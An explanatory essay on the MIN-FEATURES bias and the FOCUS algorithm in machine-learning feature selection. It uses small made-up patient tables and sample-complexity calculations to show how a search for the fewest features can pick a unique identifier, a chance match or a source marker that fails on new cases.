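# The min-features bias: how a search for the fewest features can select an identifier that does not generalise

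## Feature selection and the preference for few features

In machine learning, feature selection is the step at which a person or a program decides which columns of a table a learning algorithm can use. The MIN-FEATURES bias is a preference for hypotheses that use as few features as possible, among those that fit the training data. *Learning With Many Irrelevant Features* (Almuallim and Dietterich, 1991) named the bias and introduced FOCUS, an algorithm that follows it literally. *Irrelevant Features and the Subset Selection Problem* (John, Kohavi and Pfleger, 1994) objected that FOCUS, run on medical records, would pick the patient's social security number and so predict nothing about new patients.

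### Learning from a table of patients

Kohavi and John (1997), in *Wrappers for feature subset selection*, use heart disease as an introductory example. Each row of a table describes one patient and is called an example. The columns for age, weight and blood pressure are features, and another column, the label, records whether a doctor found heart disease. A learning algorithm uses these rows as training data to produce a classifier, a rule that predicts the label from the feature values.

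The classifier is meant to diagnose patients who are not yet in the table. To estimate how well it will do this, researchers hold back some rows as test data and count its errors on them. A classifier generalises if it stays accurate on rows it was not trained on. It overfits if it matches accidents of the training rows and is much less accurate on other rows. For example, a rule that lists every training patient's exact age, weight and blood pressure with the right diagnosis makes no training errors, but it cannot diagnose anyone whose numbers are not on the list.

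A finite table never settles which rule is right. Here is a made-up one with yes/no features:

| Patient | Over 60 | High blood pressure | Smoker | Heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | no | yes |
| B | yes | no | yes | no |
| C | no | yes | no | no |
| D | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Three yes/no features allow eight kinds of patient, and the table shows four. Each of the other four could carry either label, so 16 different rules fit the table perfectly. Every learning algorithm needs something besides the data to choose among them, which is called its inductive bias.

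The MIN-FEATURES bias chooses among the rules by finding the smallest consistent set of features. A set is consistent if no two training examples agree on all of its features but have different labels. Age alone fails because A and B are both over 60 and only A is ill. Blood pressure and smoking fail on A and C, whether used alone or together, and age with smoking fails on B and D. Of the pairs, only age with blood pressure is consistent. The bias therefore rejects every rule that depends on smoking, which leaves two of the 16. One predicts heart disease only when a patient is over 60 and has high blood pressure, and the other also predicts it when neither is true. They differ only on younger patients with normal blood pressure, and the table contains no such patients.

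*Feature Selection for Classification* (Dash and Liu, 1997) gives pseudo-code for FOCUS, which carries out this search. FOCUS checks the empty set, then every single feature, then every pair, and so on, and stops at the first subset with no inconsistency. With n features there are 2ⁿ subsets, so the search can get very long.

Adding a feature to a consistent set can never make it inconsistent, since two patients who agree on the larger set also agree on the smaller one. Consistency alone is therefore no reason to drop a feature, and features are dropped only because of the preference for small sets. Consistency also depends only on the training rows, and Dash and Liu remark on the "heavy reliance on the training dataset" of methods that use it.

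### Why drop features at all

In theory, there is no reason to drop features. Someone who knew the true probabilities could use the Bayes classifier, which predicts the most probable label for each combination of feature values, and Kohavi and John point out that extra features never lower its accuracy. The reasons for dropping features are practical. *An Introduction to Variable and Feature Selection* (Guyon and Elisseeff, 2003) gives three: better prediction, faster and cheaper predictors, and a better understanding of the process behind the data.

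The classic illustration of the gain in accuracy is an artificial task called Monk1. Thrun, Bala and colleagues (1991) used it in *The MONK's Problems* to compare learning algorithms. The examples are robots with six attributes. A robot belongs to the class if its head and body have the same shape or if its jacket is red. Whether it smiles, what it holds and whether it wears a tie make no difference. The training set has 124 of the 432 possible robots, all correctly labelled.

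Kohavi and John ran C4.5 on it, a program that builds decision trees, which test one feature at a time and branch on the result. With default settings, C4.5 built a tree with 15 tests, five of them on irrelevant features, and its error rate was 24.3%. Given only the three relevant features, its error rate was 11.1%. On the 432 robots that is 105 mistakes against 48, so the irrelevant features account for more than half of the errors, even though the data is clean and the rule is simple. Every test splits the training robots into smaller groups, and in a group of five or six, whether a robot wears a tie or smiles may separate the labels by luck. Such a feature is a chance match, meaning that it has nothing to do with the label but happens to line up with it in one finite sample.

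How much irrelevant features reduce accuracy depends on the learner. Kohavi and John note that Naive Bayes, which combines the evidence from each feature as if the features were independent given the label, loses accuracy only slowly as irrelevant features are added, though correlated features can hurt it quickly even when relevant. Recent tabular foundation models, which are pretrained networks that take a labelled table and predict new rows without further training, also differ in this respect. In *Architecture Alignment With Sparse Priors in Tabular Foundation Models*, Zhao, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) took 42 real datasets and, for every original column, added seven meaningless ones made by shuffling real columns. The median loss in R², the share of variation that a model explains, was 0.0713 for TabDPT and 0.0014 for TabPFN v2. In *Noise Immunity in In-Context Tabular Learning*, Hu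 and Ghelichi (2026) added up to 510 random columns to two informative ones, with 1,500 training rows, and TabPFN's performance stayed high and stable. Accuracy is therefore a weak reason to remove irrelevant columns for a learner like TabPFN.

Cost remains a reason to prefer few features, whichever learner is used. John and colleagues mention features whose values come from an expensive test. Bingham (2026), in *The Lagrangian Structure of Cost-Penalized Active Feature Acquisition*, applies 2026 Medicare prices to such tests and studies a program that orders them one panel at a time, weighing expected information against price. With a budget of $30 per hospital admission, the program spent 6.6% of what the full set of tests would cost, but its diagnoses across 21 conditions were poor, with a macro-F1 of 0.180, where 1 is perfect.

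The last reason is that people have to read the result. John and colleagues prefer smaller trees when error rates are similar, because smaller trees are easier to understand. Bedside scores face a stricter requirement, since staff may have to apply them from memory. *Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents* (Ruhrberg Estévez, Chiu and van der Schaar, 2026) includes a mortality checklist for cystic fibrosis with four yes/no items, three about lung function and one about intravenous antibiotics. Each item counts one point, and two points mean high risk.

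These are all arguments for fewer features, which is a weaker position than the MIN-FEATURES bias. The textbook chapter *Goals of Feature Selection* recommends "the minimum possible set that provides acceptable results", so the choice of set depends on what counts as acceptable. For FOCUS, it means perfect separation of the training labels. A modeller who means accuracy on new patients may well choose a larger set. John and colleagues give an example in which many values are missing from the table. A redundant feature can then replace the one it duplicates, and the best subset is larger than the smallest one.

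### Strong and weak relevance

The redundant twin shows that "relevant" is too coarse a word, and John and colleagues split it in two. Write Y for the label, X for the feature in question and S for all the other features together. X is strongly relevant if, for some label y and some values x and s that can occur together,

P(Y = y | X = x, S = s) ≠ P(Y = y | S = s).

In words, a person who already knows every other feature can still learn something about the label from X, so removing X costs the best possible classifier some accuracy. X is weakly relevant if that is not so, but for some smaller set T of the other features, with values t,

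P(Y = y | X = x, T = t) ≠ P(Y = y | T = t).

A weakly relevant feature helps only when certain others are absent. A feature that meets neither condition is irrelevant.

The Correlated XOR problem has five features, each with value 0 or 1. X1, X2 and X3 vary freely, while X4 is always the opposite of X2 and X5 the opposite of X3, which leaves eight equally likely cases. The label is X1 XOR X2, which is 1 when exactly one of the two is 1.

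X1 is strongly relevant because the other four features alone give only even odds of guessing the label, and adding X1 determines it. X2 is weakly relevant. It adds nothing when X1 and X4 are known, since those two already determine the label. Without X4, though, X1 alone gives only even odds, and adding X2 determines the label. X4 is weakly relevant for the same reason. X3 and X5 never help predict the label.

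The smallest sufficient sets are {X1, X2} and {X1, X4}. A method that scores features one at a time would find neither, because each feature alone leaves both labels equally likely. FOCUS has the advantage of searching whole subsets, so it can find them. John and colleagues grant that, given enough data, algorithms like it select every strongly relevant feature, no irrelevant ones, and a smallest sufficient set of the weakly relevant ones.

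The condition "given enough data" matters because the two definitions refer to the true probabilities, while FOCUS has only a sample. Suppose the sample has three cases, in which (X1, X2, X3) is (0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 1) and (1, 0, 1), with labels 0, 1 and 1. X3 matches the labels exactly, so FOCUS would stop at a single feature, either X3 or its opposite X5, both of which are irrelevant. The rule "the label equals X3" is right on half of the eight possible cases, which is no better than chance.

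### Filters and wrappers

Knowing exactly which features are relevant would not tell a modeller which to keep, because that also depends on the learner. Kohavi and John take three yes/no features, A, B and C, with all eight combinations equally likely, and a label that is true when A and B both hold or when C holds. All three features are relevant, but a learner that can only join features with "and" does best with C alone, at 87.5% accuracy, and adding either of the others to its rule makes it worse. Conversely, a linear classifier with its threshold fixed at zero may need a column that always contains 1 to shift its decision boundary, even though that column is irrelevant by any definition.

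Kohavi and John use this as an argument against filters, which select features from the data alone, before the learner runs. FOCUS is a filter. A wrapper trains the learner on each candidate subset, tests the result on held-out data and keeps the subset that scores best. Kohavi and John score subsets by five-fold cross-validation, which divides the training rows into five parts and tests on each part in turn after training on the other four. Their wrapper also favours small subsets. It subtracts 0.1% from the score for every feature, so the smaller of two subsets with equal estimated accuracy wins. Size breaks ties in this wrapper, whereas FOCUS uses it to choose among all the consistent subsets. The drawback of a wrapper is computing time, because the learner has to run again for every subset.

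Medical researchers regularly use both approaches. *What Is Missing in Surgical Risk Stratification and Outcome Prediction* (Dong, Ke and colleagues, 2026) reviews 190 studies, published up to mid-2023, that predict how patients fare after surgery. Of these, 92 use feature selection, including 46 that use wrappers and 30 that use filters. The wrapper count is generous because it includes stepwise selection by p-values, which needs no held-out patients. Most of the filters described score features one at a time, but methods closely related to FOCUS still appear elsewhere. *Positive region preserved random sampling* (2025) recommends consistency measures for very large datasets, and describes a technique from rough set theory that removes as many features as it can while the rest can still tell apart any two objects that the full set could.

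### Where the term came from

Almuallim and Dietterich presented the MIN-FEATURES bias at the 1991 conference of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). They called it appropriate "in many domains" and supported it with a theorem showing that the number of training examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of available features. The original version of their FOCUS algorithm assumed yes/no features and error-free labels.

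John and colleagues raised their 1994 objection in a paper that mainly argued for wrappers over filters. They gave it one paragraph and a footnote, and reported no experiment to test it. They thanked Dietterich, among others, for comments and advice. Kohavi and John repeated the passage almost word for word in their 1997 journal article, again without testing the objection.

Neither side disputes that small feature sets are often good, or that FOCUS finds the smallest set sufficient for the training data. The exchange left open the question of when the smallest sufficient set also predicts new cases.

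## The argument from the social security number

In their objection to FOCUS, John and colleagues assume that the columns other than the social security number are enough to determine the correct diagnosis, so FOCUS could find a good set of features. But no two patients share a number, so FOCUS can select that column alone, and a learner given only the number will "generalize very poorly". In the 1997 version, Kohavi and John softened "will" to "is expected to".

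The argument relies on the unstated condition that no other single column separates the labels. If one did, FOCUS would have two candidates of size one, and its choice would depend on the order of the columns.

### FOCUS on eight patients

A small made-up table is enough to check the argument by hand. It lists eight patients, one for each combination of three findings, A, B and C, that can be present or absent. A patient is ill exactly when A and B are both present. A clerk assigns each patient a random record number between 0 and 63.

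| Number | A | B | C | Ill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | no | no | no | no |
| 4 | no | no | yes | no |
| 27 | no | yes | no | no |
| 10 | no | yes | yes | no |
| 30 | yes | no | no | no |
| 13 | yes | no | yes | no |
| 45 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 38 | yes | yes | yes | yes |

FOCUS can check a subset of features for consistency by grouping the patients who agree on all of those features and looking for a group with both ill and healthy patients. Langley and Sage add in *Pruning Irrelevant Features from Oblivious Decision Trees* that FOCUS passes the subset it finds to ID3, a forerunner of C4.5.

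On the eight patients the search goes like this:

1. With no features, all eight patients form one group, which is mixed.
2. Finding A gives a group of four patients without it, all healthy, and a group of four with it, two of them ill. The second group is mixed.
3. Finding B fails in the same way.
4. Finding C gives two groups of four, each with one ill patient.
5. The record number gives eight groups of one patient each. A group of one cannot be mixed, so the number is consistent and FOCUS stops.

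FOCUS would select the number wherever it appeared in the order, because none of the three findings is consistent by itself. Without the number column, FOCUS rejects the same first four subsets and moves on to pairs. A with C fails, because patients 30 and 45 both have A without C and only 45 is ill. B with C fails on patients 27 and 45. A with B is consistent and is also the true rule.

A new patient arrives with number 51 and findings A and B. A learner that has only the number has no stored case that matches 51. Langley and Sage suggest that the learner should then take a vote among the nearest cases. If record numbers are just names, 51 is equally far from all eight cases, and the vote is six to two for "healthy". Every other new patient gets the same answer, so the learner misses everyone who is ill, while a rule that uses A and B is always right. If new patients have the same mix of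 findings as the old ones, the learner is right 75% of the time.

The identifier also makes the search fast, so the user would not notice the problem from the running time. Suppose a table has 20 yes/no findings and the smallest consistent set has five members. FOCUS has to reject 6,196 smaller subsets before it reaches the sets of five. If the table also includes a record number, FOCUS stops after testing at most 22 subsets.

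Langley and Sage point out that FOCUS in effect builds an oblivious decision tree, in which every node on a level tests the same feature. The tree for A and B has two levels and four leaves, while the tree for the record number has one level and eight leaves, one per patient. FOCUS minimises the number of levels regardless of the number of leaves, so it does not penalise a feature for high cardinality, which is the number of different values the feature can take. A column with a billion possible values counts as one feature, just like a yes/no column.

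### A fit that is no evidence

The record number is a unique identifier. Because its value differs for every example, it fits any labelling. If the clerk replaced the labels with the results of coin tosses, the number would still separate them perfectly.

There are 2⁸ = 256 ways to label eight patients, and the social security number can fit all of them. Findings A and B together sort the patients into four groups of two, so they can fit only the 2⁴ = 16 labellings that give both members of each group the same label. If the labels had been assigned by coin toss, A and B would have had a 1 in 16 chance of fitting them, so their fit is some evidence of a real connection. The social security number was certain to fit whether or not there was a connection, so its fit is no evidence of one.

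However, the set of all three findings also fits all 256 labellings, since no two patients in the table share all three. A learner that used A, B and C would still predict well on new patients, because each of them has one of the eight combinations already in the table, and illness depends on the combination. So a set of features can fit every labelling of the training rows and still predict well. The record number fails on new patients because their numbers are never in the table.

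### Writing the number in bits

The original version of FOCUS accepts only yes/no features, so to use a record number, someone would have to write it in binary and give each binary digit, or bit, its own column. John and colleagues note in a footnote that FOCUS would still select the number if it took up l binary features, as long as the diagnosis needed more than l other features.

The l bits of the social security number form a consistent set, so FOCUS never returns a set with more than l features. If no set of l or fewer findings separates the labels, then the set FOCUS returns includes at least one bit of the number, though not necessarily all of them.

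Kohavi and John put l at 30 because a nine-digit social security number has a billion possible values, and 2³⁰ is slightly more than a billion. They add that FOCUS would select the number over two real-valued measurements with 16 bits each, since those total 32 bits. That comparison assumes that the diagnosis depends on every bit of both measurements. A diagnosis based on a cut-off halfway up a measurement's scale depends only on the first bit, and FOCUS can select that bit without the others.

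FOCUS can also select individual bits of an identifier, so the footnote's condition is sufficient but not necessary. In the eight-patient table, the record number takes up six bits and the true rule needs only two findings, so FOCUS would not select the whole number. But the first bit is 1 for numbers from 32 upwards and 0 for the rest. The two ill patients have numbers 45 and 38, and all the healthy ones have numbers below 32. The first bit is therefore consistent by itself, and FOCUS stops there without testing A with B.

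I chose the numbers in the table so that one bit would separate the labels, but this can also happen by chance. Over eight patients, a random bit follows one of 256 equally likely patterns, and two of those separate the labels (the labels themselves and their reverse). The chance is therefore 1 in 128 for each bit, and about 5% that at least one of six bits does so. The resulting rule, "ill if the number is 32 or more", is right for about half of new patients. This is worse than using the whole number, because the learner now applies the rule to every new patient instead of falling back on the majority label.

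In bigger tables, a single bit is unlikely to separate the ill patients from the healthy ones, but a subset of the number's bits may still do so. Suppose 1,000 patients, half of them ill, have random 30-bit numbers. For any given 20 of the bits, the chance that no ill patient shares a code with a healthy one is about 79%. A search for the fewest features can therefore select part of an identifier over a rule that needs 21 findings, well below the 31 in Kohavi and John's footnote.

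### Identifier, chance match and source marker

FOCUS goes wrong with both the whole record number and its first bit, but for different reasons. The whole number is unique to each patient, so it was certain to fit the labels. The first bit fitted by chance, and the match would still be down to chance if the column held something sensible such as eye colour. Chance matches become likely when a table has few rows and many columns. With 100 irrelevant yes/no columns filled by coin tosses, there is a 54% chance that at least one separates the labels of these eight patients.

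The same table could have a different origin. Suppose a village practice issues the numbers 0 to 31 and a hospital issues 32 to 63. The practice sends everyone with both A and B to the hospital, which registers nobody else. The first bit then records where the patient was registered. It is a source marker, a feature that shows where an example came from and predicts the label only because of how the data were collected. The rule "ill if the number is 32 or more" will work as long as this referral pattern continues, but it will fail if the hospital opens a screening clinic and registers healthy people.

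Real social security numbers have not always been entirely arbitrary. Until 2011, the first three digits depended on where in the United States the holder had applied, so they were a rough marker of region.

FOCUS returns the same bit under both stories because the table is the same. No algorithm could do better from the table alone. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) distinguishes a task cue, which a model should use, from a bias cue, which it should not. If the two coincide in every example and there is no other information, the book calls the problem "conceptually unsolvable". In the hospital story, the combination of A and B is the task cue and the first bit is the bias cue. A preference for few features does not solve the problem, since it only determines which cue is selected, and here it selects the bias cue.

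In practice, the three cases differ in what it takes to expose them. The next patient will contradict a chance match about half the time, so ordinary additional data will usually remove it. More patients from the same practice and hospital will never contradict the source marker; only someone who breaks the pattern will, such as a healthy person with a hospital number. One such person is enough for FOCUS, because it rules out any subset that produces even a single mixed group.

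Most learners are less strict because they minimise average error, which a few exceptions barely change. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* discusses training sets in which at most 1% of the examples break the pattern, and the simplest remedy it gives is to find those examples and give them more weight.

Nothing of the kind helps against a unique identifier. Every further patient brings a further number, so no patient can ever contradict it.

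### Is the number irrelevant?

People disagree about what to call the social security number. Some call it an irrelevant feature that happens to fit the training data. Others say that it is rich in information, since it uniquely identifies the patient, but that this information is useless for the kinds of rule a learner searches for. The definitions of strong and weak relevance settle this only after someone decides which patients the probabilities in them refer to.

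Suppose the doctor is equally likely to see any of the eight patients in the table. Without any other knowledge, the probability that the patient is ill is 1 in 4. Once the doctor reads the social security number, that probability becomes 0 or 1, so the number is relevant. It is only weakly relevant, because a doctor who already knows A and B learns nothing more from it about whether the patient is ill.

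By the same reasoning, a doctor who knows the number already knows the diagnosis and gains nothing from findings A or B. Adding the number to the table changes both findings from strongly relevant to weakly relevant. No other feature can be strongly relevant in a table that contains a unique identifier.

On this reading, FOCUS does what John and colleagues say it does "given enough data". No feature is strongly relevant, and the social security number alone is the smallest sufficient set.

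Suppose instead that the probabilities refer to future patients, whose numbers the clerk will draw at random. Then the number has no connection with illness, whatever else the doctor knows, so it fully meets the definition of irrelevance, and A and B are strongly relevant again.

The second reading fits the purpose of the exercise, which is to diagnose people who are not in the table. It also makes better sense of the phrase "given enough data". On the first reading, enough data means a table that already contains every patient, which leaves nobody to diagnose. So "irrelevant" seems the right word for new patients. The other description is not wrong, but it combines two groups of people, since the number is informative only about patients already in the table. For example, if patient 45 has a chronic illness and comes back next year, looking up the number will predict the diagnosis very well.

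Other definitions have the same ambiguity. Langley and Sage count a feature as relevant if it belongs to some subset that is "minimally sufficient to correctly classify instances". The record number alone is such a subset for the eight patients in the table, but not for new patients. Langley and Sage presumably mean the definition to apply to new patients, since they state their goal as accuracy on novel cases.

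Almuallim and Dietterich defined relevance for yes/no features and error-free labels. As John and colleagues report it, a feature is relevant if it appears in every Boolean formula that represents the concept. "A and B" is a formula for illness that contains no bit of the record number, so every bit is irrelevant, as one would hope. But for the eight patients in the table, "the first bit is 1" is an equally correct formula that contains neither A nor B, so the two findings are also irrelevant, as is everything else in the table. John and colleagues point out the same oddity in the Correlated XOR problem, where the definition makes X2 and X4 irrelevant because each can replace the other. This is one of their reasons for wanting two degrees of relevance.

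### What can be said for FOCUS

John and colleagues write that the bias has severe implications "when applied blindly without regard for the resulting induced concept". A careful analyst would delete the social security number before running FOCUS, and would certainly notice if FOCUS returned it as the only feature needed to diagnose heart disease. The example is a warning about using the algorithm without human oversight. Almuallim and Dietterich never recommended running FOCUS on a raw hospital database.

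Restricting the table to yes/no features also helps guard against selecting an identifier, because an identifier with a billion values has to enter the table as 30 columns instead of one. When a diagnosis depends on three or four findings and the table has thousands of rows, three or four bits of a random number have practically no chance of separating the labels.

The assumption of error-free labels is more of a problem, because label errors can make a set of findings inconsistent but never the identifier. If a doctor wrongly records patient 38 as healthy, patients 38 and 45 both have A and B but different labels. A and B are then no longer a consistent set, and FOCUS would need all three findings to separate the labels. If two patients agree on all three findings but have different diagnoses, through an error or because the illness also depends on something nobody measured, no set of findings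 is consistent, and every consistent set of features includes the record number or some of its bits.

The example is also a weaker argument against filters in general than its place in the 1994 paper suggests. Relief, another filter that John and colleagues review, would not favour the number in the same way. For each patient it considers, Relief finds the nearest patient with the same label and the nearest with the other label. A feature loses weight if the patient's value differs from the first neighbour's and gains weight if it differs from the second's. A record number, treated as a name rather than a quantity, differs from both every time, so its gains and losses cancel.

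John and colleagues built a version of Relief that goes through all the patients and averages over ties. On the eight-patient table, this version gives A and B a weight of 0.42 each, C a weight of −0.58 and the social security number a weight of exactly 0. Their cut-off removes only features with weights below zero, so it would keep the social security number along with A and B. The fault in the example comes from searching for the smallest consistent set.

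Deleting the identifier by hand does not fully fix that fault. An automated rule that removes every column with as many different values as rows would probably also remove a patient's weight in grams, which is useful to know when heart disease is suspected. If the weight column stays in, FOCUS stops at it, as it did at the record number, because no two patients share a value. To use weight, the analyst has to round it until some patients share values, and the amount of rounding then helps determine which subset is the smallest consistent one.

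## What theory guarantees, and why an identifier escapes it

FOCUS has a theorem behind it. Suppose the true rule uses p of the n available features. Almuallim and Dietterich proved that, up to a constant factor, a learner that follows the MIN-FEATURES bias needs

(1/ε) [ln(1/δ) + 2ᵖ + p ln n]

training examples. Here ε is the highest error rate that the user will accept on new cases, and δ is the chance that the learner ends up with a worse rule than that. Learning theorists call such a number the sample complexity. The number of available features appears only inside a logarithm, so useless columns cost little. The number of relevant features appears as an exponent, so complicated rules cost a lot.

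Like the original FOCUS, the theorem assumes yes/no features and error-free labels. It also assumes that the training examples and new cases come independently from the same source. A social security number stored in one column violates the yes/no assumption, which is important to the proof.

### Where the formula comes from

Half of the theorem is that this many examples are enough, and it follows from a count of the possible rules. A rule on p yes/no features labels each of the 2ᵖ combinations of their values, so there are 2^(2ᵖ) possible rules for any given p features. There are C(n,p) ways to choose p features out of n, so at most C(n,p) × 2^(2ᵖ) rules use p features or fewer. FOCUS always returns one of these, because the true rule's features form a consistent set and FOCUS stops at the smallest such set.

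Now take a bad rule, one that is wrong on more than a fraction ε of cases. It fits one random example with probability below 1 − ε, and it fits m independent examples with probability below (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is at most e^(−εm). The chance that any bad rule fits all the examples is at most the number of rules times e^(−εm). Setting this product equal to δ and solving for m gives

m = (1/ε) [ln C(n,p) + 2ᵖ ln 2 + ln(1/δ)].

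Since C(n,p) is at most nᵖ, the first term is at most p ln n, which gives the theorem's expression apart from a constant.

For example, suppose three of 100 features are relevant, and the user wants an error rate of at most 10% with 95% confidence. There are 161,700 ways to choose three features and 256 rules for each choice, or about 41 million rules in all. The three terms in the bracket are 12.0, 5.5 and 3.0. They add up to 20.5, and dividing by 0.1 gives about 205 examples. The same calculation for other tables gives:

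| Available features | Relevant features | Examples that suffice |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 | 205 |
| 10,000 | 3 | 344 |
| 1,000,000 | 3 | 482 |
| 100 | 10 | 7,433 |

In the table of eight patients, with the record number written as six bits, the true rule uses two of nine features, and the formula requires 94 examples. FOCUS had far fewer than that, so its mistake does not contradict the theorem.

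The other half of the theorem is that a learner cannot manage with many fewer examples. One reason is that a rule can give any label to any of the 2ᵖ combinations, so the learner has to see most of them. Beretta, Harms and Koch (2025), in *Feature Selection and Junta Testing are Statistically Equivalent*, use parity rules to explain the separate term p ln n. A parity rule gives the label "ill" when an odd number of its features are present. If the features are independent coin tosses, two parity rules on different sets of features agree on all m examples with probability exactly 2⁻ᵐ. Suppose the true rule uses three of 100 features. With ten examples, about 158 wrong triples fit the data on average, and no algorithm can tell them from the right one. Bringing that average below one takes 18 examples.

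Beretta and colleagues also study a search very close to FOCUS. It checks every set of p features and returns any set that the examples have not ruled out. They prove that, up to a constant factor, no other algorithm can find a good set of features from fewer examples. For a fixed confidence, the search needs about

(1/ε) [√(2ᵖ ln C(n,p)) + ln C(n,p)]

examples, which can be far fewer than it takes to learn the rule itself. With 20 relevant features out of 1,000, this bracket comes to about 10,000, while 2ᵖ alone is over a million. An exhaustive search for a small consistent set therefore uses data about as efficiently as possible when the assumptions hold.

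### One column with a billion values

Suppose one column has k possible values instead of two. A rule that uses only this column can give each value its own label, so there are 2ᵏ such rules, compared with four for a yes/no column. For a social security number, k is a billion, and the natural log of the number of rules, k ln 2, is about 693 million. At an error rate of 10%, the bound is about 7 billion examples, seven times the number of possible values.

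The bound is loose, but the number of examples actually needed is also enormous. Suppose half the holders of a billion numbers are ill, in no particular pattern, and the learner sees holders drawn at random, with repeats possible. It can look up the numbers it has seen but has to guess the rest, with even odds of being right. To get the error rate down to 10%, it must have seen 80% of the numbers, which takes about 1.6 billion draws. Its diagnoses for the other 20% would still be no better than chance.

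Writing the number in binary leaves this term almost unchanged, because 2ᵖ for the 30 bits is about as large as k for the single column. However, FOCUS counts the binary form as 30 features and the single column as one, and the theorem applies only to the count of 30.

The theorem's guarantee also holds when the identifier is encoded in binary. Adding its 30 random bits to the 100 features in the example raises the requirement from 205 examples to 213. With 213 examples, FOCUS will find a rule with at most 10% errors, with 95% confidence, whichever columns it uses. The footnote by John and colleagues concerns a different case, where the diagnosis needs more features than the identifier has bits. By the same formula, a rule with 31 features would need about 15 billion examples, so the theorem guarantees nothing in that case at any realistic sample size.

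The problem arises with far fewer than a billion values. Three relevant features with ten values each have 1,000 possible combinations, which raises the requirement from 205 examples to about 7,100. So the number of features measures simplicity only if each feature has few values. A better measure is the number of combinations of values that the chosen features can take.

This gives a rough guide for rounding a column such as weight. With 1,000 patients and 100 columns to choose from, the 10% guarantee covers any rule on a single column with up to 133 values. Weights from 40 to 160 kilograms have 121 values in whole kilograms and about 120,000 in grams, so the guarantee would cover a consistent rule on weight in whole kilograms but not one on weight in grams.

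### What more data removes

Chance matches quickly become rare as patients are added. By the same counting as for the bits of the record number, a column of coin tosses separates the labels of m patients with probability 2^(1−m), if both labels occur. Among 1,000 such columns, on average about two separate the labels of ten patients. With 20 patients, the expected number is 0.002. Each further patient halves it, so ten more patients offset a thousandfold increase in columns. The number of patients needed therefore grows with the logarithm of the number of columns, as in the theorem.

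Chance matches that involve several columns persist in larger samples than single-column matches do. With ten ill and ten healthy patients, about three of the 499,500 pairs of coin-toss columns separate the labels by chance, although single columns almost never do. With 15 patients of each kind, the expected number of such pairs falls to 0.003.

FOCUS can also reject a column with many values after relatively few examples, as long as the values repeat. Beretta and colleagues show that the number of examples needed to reject a set of features grows with the square root of the number of possible combinations of their values, for the same reason that two people in a fairly small group often share a birthday. Date of birth, for example, has about 29,000 possible values over 80 years. If dates are spread evenly and are unrelated to the illness, a sample of 285 patients, half of them ill, is more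 likely than not to include an ill and a healthy patient born on the same day, which leads FOCUS to reject the column. Learning a rule from the column would take about 200,000 examples by the counting bound.

A random nine-digit code would eventually be rejected if two patients could receive the same one. With about 53,000 patients, half of them ill, at least one ill patient would probably share a code with a healthy one. Having many possible values therefore only delays rejection, whereas a social security number is never rejected at any sample size because no two patients share one.

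A source marker stays consistent for m patients with probability (1 − q)ᵐ, where q is the fraction of patients who break the pattern. If q is 1%, this probability falls to about 5% after 300 patients. If q is zero, the marker stays consistent no matter how many patients are added from the same sources.

That outcome is a success by the theorem's standard. The theorem guarantees accuracy on patients from the same source as the training examples, and for those patients the marker predicts the diagnosis correctly. Patients at the hospital's new screening clinic come from a different source, so the guarantee does not apply to them, however large the training sample.

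### Charging for values

If the fault lies in counting a column with a billion values as one feature, an obvious repair is to take the number of values into account. Minimum description length does this, and John and colleagues mention it as one version of the general preference for simple structures. It compares rules by how many bits each needs to encode the training labels, counting both the bits that describe the rule and those that list its exceptions. The writer and reader of this description already know the feature values, so only the labels need describing.

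For 1,000 patients, half of them ill, writing out the labels without any rule takes 1,000 bits. If the true rule uses three of 100 columns, describing it takes about 17 bits to name the columns and one bit for each of the eight combinations of findings, or about 25 bits in total. A rule that uses the social security number takes seven bits to name the column and one bit per patient to give the label for each number. That makes 1,007 bits, slightly more than writing out the labels without a rule.

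Description length also works when some labels are wrong, but FOCUS does not. If the table contains ten misdiagnosed patients, the writer can list them as exceptions. Giving their number takes about ten bits, and identifying them takes another 78. The full description is then about 113 bits, still far below 1,007.

Hall (1999), in *Correlation-based Feature Selection for Machine Learning*, gives an example of why scores for single columns need a similar correction. Hall takes a two-valued feature that carries no information about the label and splits it at random into three values. The split version scores higher than the original on information gain, which measures how much a feature reduces uncertainty about the label. Hall tests a measure based on description length alongside two others. Decision-tree programs use their own correction, the gain ratio.

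The repair depends on the code that the writer and reader agree on beforehand. The calculation above uses a code that lists a label for every value, which suits an arbitrary identifier. A code that can express thresholds, such as "ill if the value is above 90", is better for weight, and with it a column with many values may add very little to the description length. Whoever chooses the code has to decide which kinds of rule count as simple.

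Counting bits does not stop a learner from choosing a source marker. A yes/no column that shows whether the hospital registered the patient takes seven bits to name and two bits for its labels. That total of nine bits is lower than the total for the three findings, so a learner that minimises description length would prefer the column for the same reason FOCUS does.

### Restricting the rules

Blum and Langley (1997), in *Selection of relevant features and examples in machine learning*, count all features equally but restrict the learner to a concept class, a set of rules fixed in advance. Among the rules in the class that make the fewest training errors, they look for the one that uses the fewest features. They use the example of a social security number to explain why they specify a class.

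Suppose the class contains only cut-offs, such as "ill if the value is above c" or "ill if it is below c". Such a rule cannot look up each patient separately. If 20 patients, ten of them ill, are numbered at random, a cut-off on the number separates the labels only if all the ill patients have higher numbers than the healthy ones, or all have lower ones. The chance of that is 1 in 92,378. The number was certain to fit without the restriction, but now it can fit only by chance, and more data will remove a chance fit. In the table of eight patients, the chance was 1 in 14, and the two ill patients do have the two highest numbers, so FOCUS would still choose the number under this restriction.

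Learning theorists measure the flexibility of a class of rules by its VC dimension, the largest number of examples for which the class contains a rule for every possible labelling. For cut-offs on one column, the VC dimension is two, however many values the column has. For rules that can give each value its own label, it is the number of values, so for such rules on the social security number it is a billion. *The minimum feature set problem* (Van Horn and Martinez, 1994) bounds this dimension for single-layer neural networks that use at most s of their n inputs. Such a network compares a weighted sum of its inputs with a threshold, so it cannot use one numerical input to store a separate answer for every patient.

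The drawback is that the true rule has to be in the class, or close to a rule that is. If both very low and very high weight go with an illness, a single cut-off on weight cannot express the rule, and the learner will add other features to compensate. Drug codes are harder to handle, because each code may need its own label even though the codes are meaningful. The class could allow a table of labels for drug codes and forbid one for record numbers, but only if someone has already specified which column is which.

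Restricting the class does not remove source markers either. If a clinic assigns record numbers in order and begins to admit sicker patients in March, a cut-off on the record number may work very well for the patients already in the table.

### The cost of the search

The theorem covers how many examples are needed, but not how long the search takes. With 100 features, three of them relevant, FOCUS has to check at most 166,751 subsets. With 10,000 features and the same three relevant, it may have to check about 167 billion, although the number of examples needed rises only from 205 to 344.

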